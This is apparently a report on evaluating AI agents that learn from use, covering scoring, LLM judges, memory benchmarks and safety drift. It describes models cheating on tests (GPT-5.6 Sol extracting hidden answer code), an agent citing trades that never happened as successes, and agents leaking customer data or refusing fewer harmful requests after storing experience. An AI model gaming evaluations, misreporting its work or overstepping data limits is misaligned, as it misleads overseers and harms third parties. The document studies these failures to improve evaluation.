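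The evaluator also has to decide how a violation affects the score. Suppose the assistant prepares the sales summary ten times. Six runs produce a correct page and follow the rules, two produce a wrong page, and two produce a correct page but use a finance folder the assistant wasn't allowed to open. The success rate is 60% if those last two runs count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 75% if the evaluator discards them.

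In June, METR (2026) had to make the same choice for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with much larger consequences. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

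| How METR counts the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The same runs give estimates that differ by a factor of at least 24. Discarding the cheating runs gives the widest interval because it leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust.

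Counting cheating as failure makes sense for someone deciding whether to rely on the agent's work. It is less suitable for measuring the limits of a model's ability, because a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. A report that gives only one figure should at least state how it counted cheating.

### Relations that must hold between runs

Metamorphic tests need no known right answer. For example, a tester can change "the team" to "my team" and check that the recipients stay the same. Barr and colleagues call such a test a partial oracle because it can check only some aspects of correctness. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and Sanchez, 2016) and *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018) review the use of these tests in ordinary software.

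For the sales summary, a tester could check three relations:

| Change to the input | What should happen to the page |
|---|---|
| Shuffle the rows in finance's file | All figures stay the same. |
| Add €1,000 to the northern region's closed sales | The northern figure and the total rise by €1,000, and the other figures stay the same. |
| Rename a large customer in the database | The page stays the same. |

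A test that renamed a customer could have flagged the customer table in September, before anyone had mentioned the contractors. The tester would have needed to know only that a summary by region shouldn't depend on a customer's name. But that rule is still an assumption about what the manager wants, and the test would raise a false alarm for a manager who likes to see the largest customers.

Metamorphic tests usually miss errors that are the same in both runs. If the assistant emails the whole sales department each time, all three relations can still hold.

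Random variation between runs causes false alarms. Suppose the assistant chooses the right recipients in 90% of runs and the whole department in the other 10%, whatever the wording of the request. Two runs with different wordings will then differ 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. A tester should first measure how often two runs of the identical request differ, then check whether runs differ more often when the wording changes.

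### Rubrics and Anthropic's Outcomes feature

A rubric lists the criteria that a good result has to meet, and a person or an LLM judge scores each one. For the sales summary, it might read:

> 1. Every figure matches finance's closed file for September.
> 2. The recipients are exactly the nine members of the regional team.
> 3. The email and its attachments contain no customer names.
> 4. A reader can see at a glance which regions did well.

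A rubric allows for many different pages. But if each criterion has equal weight, a page that leaks customer names still scores 75%, so breaking a serious constraint should fail the whole run. Rubrics also tend to omit whatever their author didn't think of; this one, for example, would have had no third line in September.

Anthropic's hosted agents have a feature called Outcomes that grades their work against a rubric. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the developer supplies a task description and the rubric. The agent produces a draft, and a separate model call, the grader, scores it and explains which criteria failed. The agent then revises the draft until the grader passes it or the loop reaches its limit, which is three iterations by default and 20 at most. If the rubric doesn't fit the task, for instance because it contradicts the description, the grader returns "failed" and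 the loop stops.

The grader works in its own context, so the agent's reasoning can't persuade it that a weak draft is good. According to *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a guide on Anthropic's developer site, the grader uses the same model and tools as the agent. It may therefore share the agent's blind spots. The guide also says the grader starts with only the rubric and the finished work. This means it may not notice that the agent opened a forbidden folder, and its verdict on an email comes too late if the agent has already sent it.

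Nowicki and Bhat demonstrate the loop with a brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The brief had to include the finances of a named operator, and the rubric required its net profit or loss from an official annual or quarterly report. The grader rejected the first draft, which cited a news article, and the second, which cited a press release that the company had filed with the US financial regulator. The third draft passed after about 13 minutes.

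The grader could reject the press release only because the person who wrote the rubric knew the difference between the two sources and had included it in the rubric. The original task would have allowed either source. Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default, and they advise making the rubric more specific than the task.

A rubric therefore moves the problem of specifying the goal from the request to the scoring criteria. This is often an improvement, because a company can write a rubric once, have colleagues review it and add a line after each mistake. But the sales manager left "no customer names" out of her request because it hadn't occurred to her, and she might leave it out of the rubric for the same reason.

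Anthropic suggests giving Claude a good example and asking it to turn the example's strengths into criteria. This works well for layout but less well for prohibitions, because an earlier page without customer names doesn't show whether the manager wanted them left out or the author had no room.

Anthropic reports that, in its own tests, Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 percentage points over ordinary prompting. The page reporting this result doesn't show how closely the rubrics matched the measure of success. If they matched closely, the agent would have received detailed hints about how its work would be scored.

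A rubric can also come from persistent state. Spiral, a writing agent from the company Every, scores drafts against editorial principles and a description of the user's voice, both retrieved from memory. If the office assistant took its rubric from a memory that held a wrong note about "the team", it would send the page to the wrong people and score the result as correct.

### How reliable LLM judges are

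An LLM judge reads the request and either the result or the trace, then returns a verdict, usually with reasons. It can assess whether a page is clear, which a script can't. Researchers check whether to trust it by comparing its verdicts with people's.

Raw agreement can be misleading. If a judge and a person each pass 90% of runs at random, they still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

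κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In this example, 91% observed agreement gives a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

*What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) scores an agent's goals, plans and actions, and *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) scores agents in conversations with simulated users. The benchmarks *iOSWorld* (2026) and *iPrefBench* (2026) test phone agents, and *ClawTrack* (2026) examines the individual steps of autonomous agents.

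| Benchmark | What judges and people scored | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* | 117 traces in two sets | Average alpha of 0.73 and 0.67 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Subgoals within tasks | Kappa of 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *iOSWorld* | 128 runs | Correlation of 0.85 between rubric scores |
| *ClawTrack* | 50 turns, each on four qualities | Kappa of 0.85, against 0.87 among people |
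| *iPrefBench* | Rubric criteria in 100 runs | 95.7% agreement, kappa of 0.89 |

These figures are high, but they mostly measure whether a judge applies given criteria as a person would. For example, *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a test of agents that work with images, gave its human annotators exactly the same criteria and data as the judge. That is a fair comparison, but if the criteria don't mention customer names, both the annotators and the judge will approve the leaked table.

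The agreement is also least informative for unclear cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* counts cases that people found ambiguous as agreement with the judge, which raises the agreement score where the right result is in doubt. In *ClawTrack*, agreement was lower on whether the agent had checked its results sufficiently than on whether it had pursued the right goal, probably because "sufficiently" leaves more room for opinion.

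Lù and colleagues set judges a harder test. They asked people to write pairs of similar instructions that differed in one important requirement, then record themselves carrying out each one on a computer. They swapped the recordings within each pair, so that each instruction was matched with competent work that didn't meet it. In one case, the instruction called for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it correctly. The judge had to notice the wrong shape in a recording of 115 steps.

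The best judge, GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness, reached a balanced accuracy of 80.9% on the 528 hardest cases and 92.6% on the easier ones. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on valid and invalid work, so guessing scores 50%. Judges fail less often in ordinary use than on the hard cases, which the researchers selected because three other models struggled with them. The hard cases are still a useful warning about work that looks finished, like the page with the customer table. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 approved a run that completed the task but also published material nobody had asked for.

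Judges with similar overall accuracy made very different errors. On the hard cases, GPT-5.5 accepted 71.8% of valid work and wrongly accepted 10% of invalid work. Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller open model that received the whole recording at once, accepted 93.8% of valid work but also 38.5% of invalid work. If an agent's true success rate is s, the rate that a judge reports is:

reported rate = s × (valid work accepted) + (1 − s) × (invalid work accepted)

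An agent that succeeds half the time would score 41% with GPT-5.5 as the judge and 66% with Qwen. An evaluator who changed judges between September and October could mistake the resulting shift in scores for learning, or miss real learning. Even with the same judge, a true ten-point improvement would appear as only about six points.

If people have labelled a sample of similar runs, the evaluator can estimate both acceptance rates and solve the equation for s. But these rates may change as the agent changes. If an assistant learns to write more polished summaries, the judge could accept wrong figures more often.

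Misses matter even more when the agent learns from the judge's verdicts, as in ReasoningBank. Lù and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, in which no judge reached 70% precision on 1,302 traces from web agents, meaning that more than 30% of the runs each judge approved had failed. An agent that trusted those verdicts would store many failures as proven methods. Verdicts about the causes of safety failures need the same human checks.

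### Comparing two results

Choosing the better of two pages is often easier than scoring one. The evaluator shows a person or an LLM judge two results for the same request and asks which is better. For example, to test whether a stored note helps, the manager could compare two versions of October's page, one written with the note and one without, while not being told which is which.

When a reader picks the better of two pages, her choice shows only which one she prefers. If both pages break a constraint by including customer names, one of them still wins. She may also prefer an attractive page with a wrong figure to a plain one that is correct, so the evaluator should check the figures and constraints separately.

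LLM judges are also sensitive to the order and length of answers, according to earlier research cited by Lù and colleagues. A simple precaution against order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed, and record a tie if the verdict changes. Length bias is harder to correct for because a longer summary is sometimes better.

### Acceptance by the user

Barr and colleagues observe that when no other oracle is adequate, a person has to decide, and that person may know about expectations that nobody has written down. For an under-specified goal, that person should be the user. The assistant can save the email as a draft, and the manager can send it, edit it or reject it. Of these methods, only this one can reveal a preference she forms when she sees the draft.

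Her approval can still be a mistake, as it was when she passed the customer table in September. Her decision also affects the customers, who have an interest in who sees their names. And she may judge the same page differently on another day, just as METR's maintainers rejected patches that their projects had already accepted.

She can't review 20 runs after every change either, so the evaluator has to use her judgements to build automated checks. Once she explains in October that two recipients are contractors, the evaluator can add a script that searches outgoing emails for customer names. An LLM judge can then focus on questions that code can't settle, such as whether the page is clear.

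If a page has to pass every check, each added check can reject more good pages. Five checks that each independently reject 5% of good pages will together reject 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23% of them. The evaluator should therefore keep showing the manager some of the rejected pages, and correct or remove any check that rejects work she would have accepted.

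## How to measure learning, forgetting and adaptation

Suppose an evaluator scores the office assistant's work every month, and the average rises from 65 out of 100 in September to 75 in December. The assistant may have learned from the manager's corrections, or it may have been lucky or received easier requests in December. It may also have improved at one job while getting worse at another.

### Why a rising score is weak evidence

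Changes in difficulty can look like learning, or hide it. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) gave agents a long series of puzzles in which the same kinds of puzzle returned with new inputs. Each puzzle had a budget for hints and wrong answers. One agent kept nothing between puzzles, so it couldn't learn. With every model, it still used 3 to 16 percentage points more of its budget when a kind of puzzle returned than when it first appeared, presumably because the returning puzzles happened to be harder. If they had been easier, the agent would have seemed to learn.

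Scores also vary by chance from run to run. Lin and colleagues froze one agent's skill and ran it 50 times on the same simulated trading task. On average it scored 0.817 above an agent without the skill, but in seven of the 50 runs it scored lower. They report a standard deviation of 0.912, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.56 to 1.08 for the average. With the same average and standard deviation from only five runs, the interval would have been about −0.3 to 1.9, too wide to rule out that the skill was useless.

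An average can also hide a lost ability. If the assistant scored 90 on the sales summary and 40 on the holiday rota in September, then 70 and 80 in December, its average rose by 10 points, but the sales summary, which the manager reads, got 20 points worse.

### Isolating what the agent learned

A fair test removes these explanations one at a time:

1. Give the agent its tasks in a fixed order, so that the tester knows what it had experienced before each update.
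2. Save a frozen copy of its persistent state at chosen points. These copies are the checkpoints, with K0 before any update, K1 after the first, and so on.
3. Test each checkpoint on the same held-out tasks, from which the agent never learns, and report each ability separately.
4. Run a paired baseline, the same agent on the same tasks with updates switched off.
5. Test the checkpoint again with its persistent state switched off.

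Using the same held-out tasks each time keeps the difficulty constant. The tests have to run on a read-only copy of the agent, or the agent would learn from them. For the office assistant, the copy also needs a dummy mailbox so that the tests don't send real emails.

The state-off test shows whether an improvement depends on the stored notes. An assistant with fixed weights should do about as well without its notes as one that never wrote any, so steps 4 and 5 should give similar results. If they don't, the difference may come from chance, from old files in the workspace or from extra instructions that the learning method adds to the prompt.

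These measurements take many runs. Testing three conditions (learning, baseline and state off) on ten held-out tasks at six checkpoints, with five repeats each, takes 900 runs, and those cover only one history of corrections.

### EvoPathBench and its three designs

Lin and colleagues built this procedure into EvoPathBench (September 2026), a benchmark of 1,800 task streams in which agents trade on a simulated market. They combined public records from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with generated prices that behave similarly. Each stream has five learning tasks with an opportunity to update after each one, which gives the checkpoints K0 to K5. There are 600 streams of each design:

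| Design | The five learning tasks | What the held-out tasks test |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulation | Five from one kind of market | Whether learning carries over to new tasks |
| Interference | Two from one kind of market, then three from other kinds | Whether the first ability survives |
| Reversal | Three under one rule, then two under the opposite rule | Whether the agent revises the rule |

To test accumulation, the office assistant would prepare five sales summaries. To test interference, it would prepare two summaries, then a rota, an expense claim and a travel booking. To test reversal, finance would move its closed figures to a new file after the third summary and leave outdated figures in the old file.

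The six kinds of market include steady trends, prices that return to an underlying value, sudden jumps and tight limits on risk. In half of the streams, the agent's own orders also move the price. A task lasts 24 market steps, and the agent can place orders at three of them. Its score is:

score = return on starting wealth − 0.01 × number of broken rules − 2 × excess drawdown

Drawdown is the largest fall from a previous peak, and only the part beyond the permitted limit counts against the score. An agent that earns 4%, breaks one rule and has a drawdown of 22% under a 20% limit scores 0.04 − 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.01.

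### The measures, on invented scores

The first measure is the gain over the baseline, the average difference on held-out tasks between the learning agent and the agent with updates off. The state-use effect is the same calculation against the state-off run. Suppose three held-out office tasks at K5 produce these scores out of 100:

| Held-out task | Learning assistant | Baseline | Notes switched off |
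|---|---|---|---|
| Sales summary | 90 | 60 | 62 |
| Regional forecast | 85 | 65 | 66 |
| Holiday rota | 65 | 70 | 70 |

The gain is (30 + 20 − 5) / 3 = 15 points, and the state-use effect is (28 + 19 − 5) / 3 = 14 points. So nearly all the gain depends on the notes, even though they make the rota worse.

Retention loss applies to the interference design. It compares the score at K2, when the agent has just learned the first ability, with the score at K5:

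retention loss = max(0, score at K2 − score at K5)

Because the loss can't go below zero, one copy's improvement doesn't cancel another copy's decline. Lin and colleagues report the mean loss and also the mean of the worst 20% and the worst 10% of losses, a measure that finance calls conditional value at risk. They subtract the baseline's figure from each, since random variation produces "losses" even in an agent that has nothing to forget. With ten copies of the office assistant, each with a different history, the calculation could look like this:

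| | Losses in the ten copies | Mean | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning assistant | 40, 10 and eight zeros | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Baseline | 4 in five copies, zero in five | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Difference | | 3 | 21 | 36 |

A vendor that looked only at the mean would see 3 points of extra forgetting and probably ignore it, even though one customer in ten would have an assistant that had lost 40 points.

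Revision gain applies to the reversal design. The tester uses a task under the new rule and scores it at K3, before the agent has seen any evidence of the change, then again after one and two learning tasks under the new rule:

| | K3 | K4 | K5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning assistant | 40 | 55 | 75 |
| Baseline | 60 | 62 | 65 |

After one update, the revision gain is (55 − 40) − (62 − 60) = 13 points. After two, it is (75 − 40) − (65 − 60) = 30 points. The learning assistant started 20 points behind the baseline because of its old rule and finished 10 ahead, so 20 of the 30 points only repaired the damage from that rule.

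### What EvoPathBench found

The main experiments used two models, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3, and nine methods for carrying experience from one task to the next. Among these, Context keeps the raw history of recent tasks, and Reflection stores a lesson from each task. Single-Evidence Memory turns one task into a rule, while Consolidated Memory requires a second task to support the rule.

The other five methods write skills. SkillOpt makes small edits to one document, while SkillBoost drafts several versions and checks them against earlier cases. SkillX maintains a library with three levels of detail, and SkillGrad keeps a record of recurring successes and failures. Trace2Skill combines several analyses of the agent's traces.

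In this table, higher is better for gains, state use and revision, and lower is better for losses. All figures except state use are relative to the baseline.

| Method | Gain, similar tasks | Gain, shifted tasks | State use | Worst 10% | Worst 20% | Mean loss | Revision after two updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | 0.540 | −0.061 | 0.160 | −5.505 | −3.229 | −0.685 | 0.021 |
| Reflection | 0.169 | 0.162 | 0.015 | −2.597 | −1.637 | −0.360 | −0.331 |
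| Single-Evidence Memory | −0.460 | −0.166 | −0.208 | −2.270 | −1.369 | −0.312 | 0.716 |
| Consolidated Memory | −0.036 | 0.062 | 0.127 | −2.010 | −1.202 | −0.255 | −0.180 |
| SkillOpt | 0.763 | −0.273 | −0.032 | 5.204 | 2.767 | 0.528 | 0.414 |
| SkillBoost | 1.597 | 0.537 | 1.238 | −1.662 | −1.044 | −0.207 | 0.284 |
| SkillX | 0.252 | −0.091 | 0.089 | −5.105 | −3.096 | −0.662 | 0.187 |
| Trace2Skill | 0.822 | 0.293 | 0.450 | −3.143 | −2.164 | −0.476 | 0.225 |
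| SkillGrad | 0.555 | −0.383 | 0.005 | −2.112 | −1.142 | −0.219 | 0.619 |

"Similar" tasks have new prices and parameters, and "shifted" tasks also change how the agent sees the market or whom it trades against. SkillBoost did best on both, but its gain on shifted tasks (0.537) was only about a third of its gain on similar ones (1.597). SkillOpt and SkillGrad beat the baseline on similar tasks but fell below it on shifted ones, which suggests that their skills fitted the training conditions too closely.

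These rankings need some caution because the main results have no confidence intervals, and because SkillBoost and the benchmark come from the same team. Trace2Skill also had to update after every task, although it was designed to collect a varied pool of traces first, so the test doesn't show how well it works when used as intended.

SkillBoost's average gain on shifted tasks was positive, but the frozen skill that usually helped on a similar task scored below the baseline on a shifted one in 48 of 50 repeated runs. A company that adopted SkillBoost because of its average gain could still end up with a skill that consistently made results worse.

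A checkpoint's value also depends on the model that uses it. Skills that SkillBoost produced with Qwen3.8-Max raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by 1.96, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B's by only 0.03. A vendor that replaces an agent's model should therefore retest the agent's existing notes.

### How much of this is forgetting?

Lin and colleagues conclude that losses are concentrated in a minority of streams. Their results for SkillOpt support this, since the worst 10% of cases account for about 87% of the total loss (0.1 × 12.666 out of a mean of 1.454). But the same calculation gives about 81% for the baseline, which has no stored knowledge to lose, so some of the concentration must come from the market and the model's randomness rather than from learning.

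SkillOpt is also the only method whose losses exceeded the baseline's, which is the benchmark's clearest evidence of harmful forgetting. Its performance fell in fewer cases than the baseline's (20.8% against 23.6%), but by more on average when it did (5.631 against 3.113). These rates and averages don't multiply exactly to the reported means, possibly because the researchers averaged over groups, so the split is approximate.

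The other methods lost less than the baseline, but not necessarily because they remembered well. An agent that always follows the same stored advice may vary less from run to run, and an agent that has learned little has little to forget. Retention is therefore only informative alongside the gain. Context, for example, has the best retention figures in the table but no gain on shifted tasks.

### When the rule changes

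No method adapted reliably to a changed rule. None of the revision gains remained statistically significant after a Holm correction for multiple comparisons.

Single-Evidence Memory has the highest revision gain after two updates, at 0.716, but most of that gain was recovery from a bad start, as with the invented assistant that started 20 points behind. Its score relative to the baseline was −0.628 before the new evidence, −0.157 after the first update and 0.088 after the second. SkillOpt and Trace2Skill got worse after the first update and recovered after the second. SkillBoost rose from −0.283 to 0.383 after the first update and fell back to 0.001 after the second.

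A tester who checked SkillBoost only at K4 would have reported a success, so the evaluation should continue for some time after the agent first seems to have adapted. For the office assistant, this would mean testing it on the first three summaries after finance moves the figures.

### The same lessons in a different order

In a smaller experiment, Lin and colleagues kept the five learning tasks the same and changed only their order:

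| Method | Gain, original order | Gain, reversed | Gain, another fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated Memory | 0.479 | 2.355 | 2.355 |
| SkillOpt | 5.615 | −3.852 | 0.906 |
| SkillBoost | −0.205 | 5.887 | 0.616 |

A different method wins in each order, and the differences are much larger than those between methods in the main results, which average over many more streams. Evaluators who use only one task order can therefore get almost any ranking. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the source of the database questions in Anthropic's memory study, reduces this problem by averaging five runs per task, potentially in different orders.

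### What trading can show about an office

Trading makes the experiment easy to control because the researchers can reverse a rule whenever they choose, replay a market exactly and score every decision as a number. They also argue that financial market data is rare in models' training data, which makes it harder for an agent to succeed by recalling what it was trained on.

The agents made only three decisions per task and couldn't search files, read email or run code. Prices also move for reasons that have nothing to do with the agent, so a good decision can lose money, whereas emailing the wrong person in an office is always a mistake. Five updates are few compared with the corrections an assistant will collect over years, and a complete reversal is simpler than most changes. For example, finance may move its sales figures but leave the forecast where it was, so the assistant has to revise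 only half of a rule.

Forgetting is probably less harmful for coding agents, because they learn quickly from a failed test that something is wrong and can reread the code if their notes are out of date. For them, a changed rule might be a new version of a software library they have used for months.

The benchmark is good evidence that an agent can improve on familiar tasks while getting worse on shifted ones, and that the order of its experience can determine the outcome. Its scores and rankings are a poor guide to which method a company should use for its sales summaries. Lin and colleagues consider the three designs transferable and call tests in other fields a critical next step.

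### Evo-Memory and the value of similar tasks

An easier way to build a stream is to put existing tasks in a row. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evo-Memory* with ten datasets, including school mathematics, science questions, tool use and text games. After each task, the agent found out whether its answer was correct and could update its memory. *Evo-Memory* measured accuracy on questions, success on longer tasks, the number of steps, and how stable the results were when the task order changed.

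Evo-Memory compares more than ten kinds of memory, including two that it introduces. ExpRAG stores each task with its result and retrieves the most similar ones later. ReMem also lets the agent review what it has retrieved and discard what doesn't help, any number of times before it acts.

On the text games and planning tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average success rate was 24% in the basic setup, 63% with ExpRAG and 78% with ReMem. On single questions, its average score rose only from 0.54 to 0.59 with ExpRAG and 0.58 with ReMem. The models are now old, but the gains probably differed because household games repeat the same actions with different objects, while solving one competition mathematics problem helps little with the next.

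ReMem's gain correlated with the similarity of tasks within a dataset, at 0.717 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.563 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. There were only about ten datasets, so the weaker correlation could be due to chance, but the direction is plausible. The correlations suggest that the office assistant will learn more from twelve sales summaries than from twelve unrelated requests.

Storing failed attempts in memory lowered agents' success rates. When ExpRAG stored failures along with successes, its success rate on the household game ALFWorld with Gemini 2.5 Flash was 25%, compared with 59% in the main experiment. ReMem's rate fell only from 66% to 57%. ReasoningBank benefited from failures, but it first turned them into written warnings. ExpRAG shows the model the record of the failed attempt as an example, which seems to encourage the model to repeat it.

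Task order affected scores here too. With Claude, ExpRAG averaged 57% on two games when the tasks went from easy to hard and 69% when they went from hard to easy. ReMem varied less, averaging 77% and 81% in the same two orders.

Wei and colleagues score agents while they work through the stream of tasks and don't test frozen checkpoints. Their results show that some kinds of memory help on the next task, but not whether the agent can still do the tasks it learned first.

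### Continual-ARC and the rule that didn't arrive

Lenton and colleagues test old abilities directly. Their main stream has 25 puzzle types, each of which appears eight times with a different input. A puzzle shows a grid of coloured cells, and the agent must work out the rule that turns it into another grid. The agent can ask for an example or submit an answer, and is told only whether the answer is correct. Each example and each wrong answer uses one point of a 16-point budget, and an unsolved puzzle counts as using all 16.

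The paired baseline is the same agent with its memory wiped before every puzzle. The share learned compares the agent's spending with this baseline and with a perfect memory, which pays only the first time it meets each type:

share learned = (baseline − agent) / (baseline − perfect memory)

If the baseline uses 40% of its budget, an agent with perfect memory would use 10%, and the tested agent uses 25%, then the tested agent has learned (40 − 25) / (40 − 10) = 50% of what it could have. After the stream, the researchers freeze the agent and give it 100 new puzzles of types it has met and 100 of types it hasn't. For these tests, they report how much less of the budget the agent used than the baseline, as a share of what the baseline used.

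Most of the agents learned little. Without special guidance, GLM-5.3 Flash in a harness called prime-agent saved 25% on familiar types (95% interval 17% to 33%). A simple program that replayed the examples it had already paid for saved 44% in the main run. On unfamiliar types, the agent saved about 8% (3% to 12%), and it took 62 plays of that test, counting those by both the agent and its memory-wiped twin, to be confident that the saving was real.

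Part of the poor result came from how the harness selected notes to show the agent. The agent had written down a rule for every puzzle type, but the harness showed it only six entries at a time and picked them without information about which puzzle was coming. The agent saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when its notes contained it, about 26%.

A state-off test, which runs the agent without its notes, can't distinguish an agent that fails to use good notes from one whose notes are worthless, because removing the notes makes little difference in either case. The evaluator also needs a log of which entries entered the context. If the right entry was missing from the context, the vendor should fix retrieval. If it was there and didn't help, the problem is the entry itself or how the model used it.

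Other harnesses failed at other steps. The prime-agent harness kept an entry for later sessions only if the model marked it as global, which GPT-6 Luna never did. The skills in hermes-agent loaded every time, but they contained general advice that didn't lower the spending. OpenClaw never moved anything into its long-term memory, but the test was not entirely fair to it because its memory search had no access to the outside service it needed.

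All three did much better when the researchers told them to write a program for each puzzle type, check it against the examples, store it and reuse it. With this guidance, the harnesses saved between 62% and 72% on familiar types with GPT-6 Luna, and GLM-5.3 Flash in prime-agent saved 74%. On unfamiliar types, the guidance made no measurable difference in the main runs. The models could evidently write useful lessons, but didn't do so without guidance.

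### Problems with the baseline

A low baseline can make an agent seem to learn when it is only recovering performance lost to its harness. The small model Qwen3.5-9B solved 18 of the 100 unfamiliar puzzles in the prime-agent harness with an empty memory, but 31 in a simple loop without the harness. Because of this problem, Lenton and colleagues report absolute spending alongside the savings.

Running the baseline at a different time can also distort the result. The provider of GLM-5.3 Flash changed how it served the model between the researchers' runs. The agent seemed to save 10% on unfamiliar types when they compared three guided runs with a baseline from before the change, but it saved 1% against baselines from the same weeks as the guided runs. A vendor that tests its agent in December against a September baseline could make the same mistake without noticing.

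One run through the stream is not enough either. In three runs on the same puzzles, the unguided agent saved 12%, 29% and 37% on familiar types. Testing the final state more often makes each figure more precise, but it can't show that the agent might have written better or worse notes in another run.

### When nobody tells the agent its score

In all three benchmarks, the evaluator knows the reference goal and the agent gets accurate feedback after every task. Lenton and colleagues also show the agent a label for the puzzle type, because recognising a familiar problem is a separate skill from remembering its solution. When the manager writes "get the regional numbers out to everyone", the office assistant gets no such label and often gets no feedback.

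Even with an exact score, an agent may not know what caused it. In one stream that Lin and colleagues publish in full, an agent with the Context method placed several orders in its first two tasks. The market didn't fill any of them, so the agent kept its 20 units while the price rose, and it received a positive score. In the third task, it placed more sell orders, citing its earlier sales as successful, although the record in its context showed no trades. The market didn't fill those either. On the same stream, SkillGrad produced a skill with an instruction to check whether the agent's orders had gone through.

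The manager's feedback is far less exact than a trading score. Her September reply corrected the figures and recipients but did not mention the customer table, so a learning test that used only such replies would have recorded a success. The evaluator therefore has to score the agent against the complete reference goal, including the ban on customer names, but give it only the feedback a user would plausibly give, sometimes late and sometimes not at all.

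Running the same stream under both kinds of feedback would show how much the agent depends on good information. If the assistant gains 15 points when it is given its exact score and 6 when it is given only the manager's replies, the vendor should expect a gain closer to 6 in use. The second figure can also be negative, as ACE's loss of accuracy on financial reports showed.

This still requires a reference goal. If the manager only knows what she wants when she sees it, the evaluator can have her compare pages from K0 and K5 blind to measure whether the assistant has come closer to her taste.

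## Unsafe behaviour learned from ordinary use

An assistant can match the manager's taste more closely and still do more harm to other people. She judges the work she sees, but a lesson she approved of may also affect emails she never checks.

### How a useful rule reaches the wrong person

In January the sales manager asks the office assistant for a sales report to prepare for a meeting. It sends her the totals by region, and she replies that she needs the customers too. The assistant stores a rule:

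> Sales reports: always attach the full customer table.

The next three reports go only to her, and she thanks the assistant each time. In April she asks it to "send our packaging supplier the spring sales report so they can plan". The assistant attaches the table, which gives the supplier every customer's name and what each one pays.

Nobody attacked the assistant. Her feedback rewarded a habit that worked in one setting, and the assistant stored that habit as a general rule. It then applied the rule to a later task in a different setting, where it caused harm. The October note about customer names doesn't help, because it covers only the monthly summary.

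She didn't state the rule's limit in either request. She left out "for me only" in January because she was the only recipient, and "no customer data" in April because she wasn't thinking about the table. Without the stored rule, the April omission would probably have been harmless, because the assistant would have had no reason to attach a table. The rule also makes the assistant less likely to ask a question, because the assistant now seems to know what a sales report contains.

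A narrower rule, "attach the table when the report is for the sales manager", would have prevented the leak. But her three thank-yous fit both rules equally well, because every report so far had gone to the same person. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 683 papers, argues more generally that success in one task is evidence that an update is useful but does not authorise its wider use.

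Hostile content can also enter an agent's memory and cause harm later. The learning phase in *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) included malicious tasks, so the results can't isolate the effect of ordinary use.

### The study that named misevolution

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term "misevolution" for cases where an agent changes itself in an unintended direction, with undesirable or harmful results. They studied changes to weights, memory, tools and workflows. Their results for memory and tools are the most relevant to an agent with fixed weights.

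In one memory experiment, a coding agent wrote down strategies while working through three rounds of ordinary software repairs. Before it had any stored strategies, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With them, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding an instruction to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

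To test tools that agents write for themselves, the researchers gave eight models 25 pairs of similar tasks. The first task was harmless and gave the agent a reason to write a tool, for example to unpack an archive. In the second, careless use of such a tool could do damage. On average, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In 34.5% of all cases the tool itself had a flaw, and in 31.0% the tool was sound but the agent skipped a necessary check when using it. Inspecting each tool when the agent writes it would miss almost half of these failures. The 65.5% figure has no paired baseline from agents without an existing tool, so some of the agents might have made the same mistakes with a tool written from scratch.

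One of the study's examples closely resembles the customer table. An agent wrote a tool that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer data. The agent later used the tool on medical data and left in ages and postal codes, which can be enough to identify a patient.

### Why harmless experience can weaken caution

Agents can refuse fewer harmful requests after learning from ordinary work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that had collected experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household. With this experience, every model carried out more of the harmful requests in each of three benchmarks. On BrowserART, a set of harmful browser tasks, the share that GPT-4o carried out rose from 37% to 50%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's share rose from 17%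 to 23%.

Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART requests originally, 38% with the extra instructions and 51% with the experience, so the increase came from the content of the experience rather than its length.

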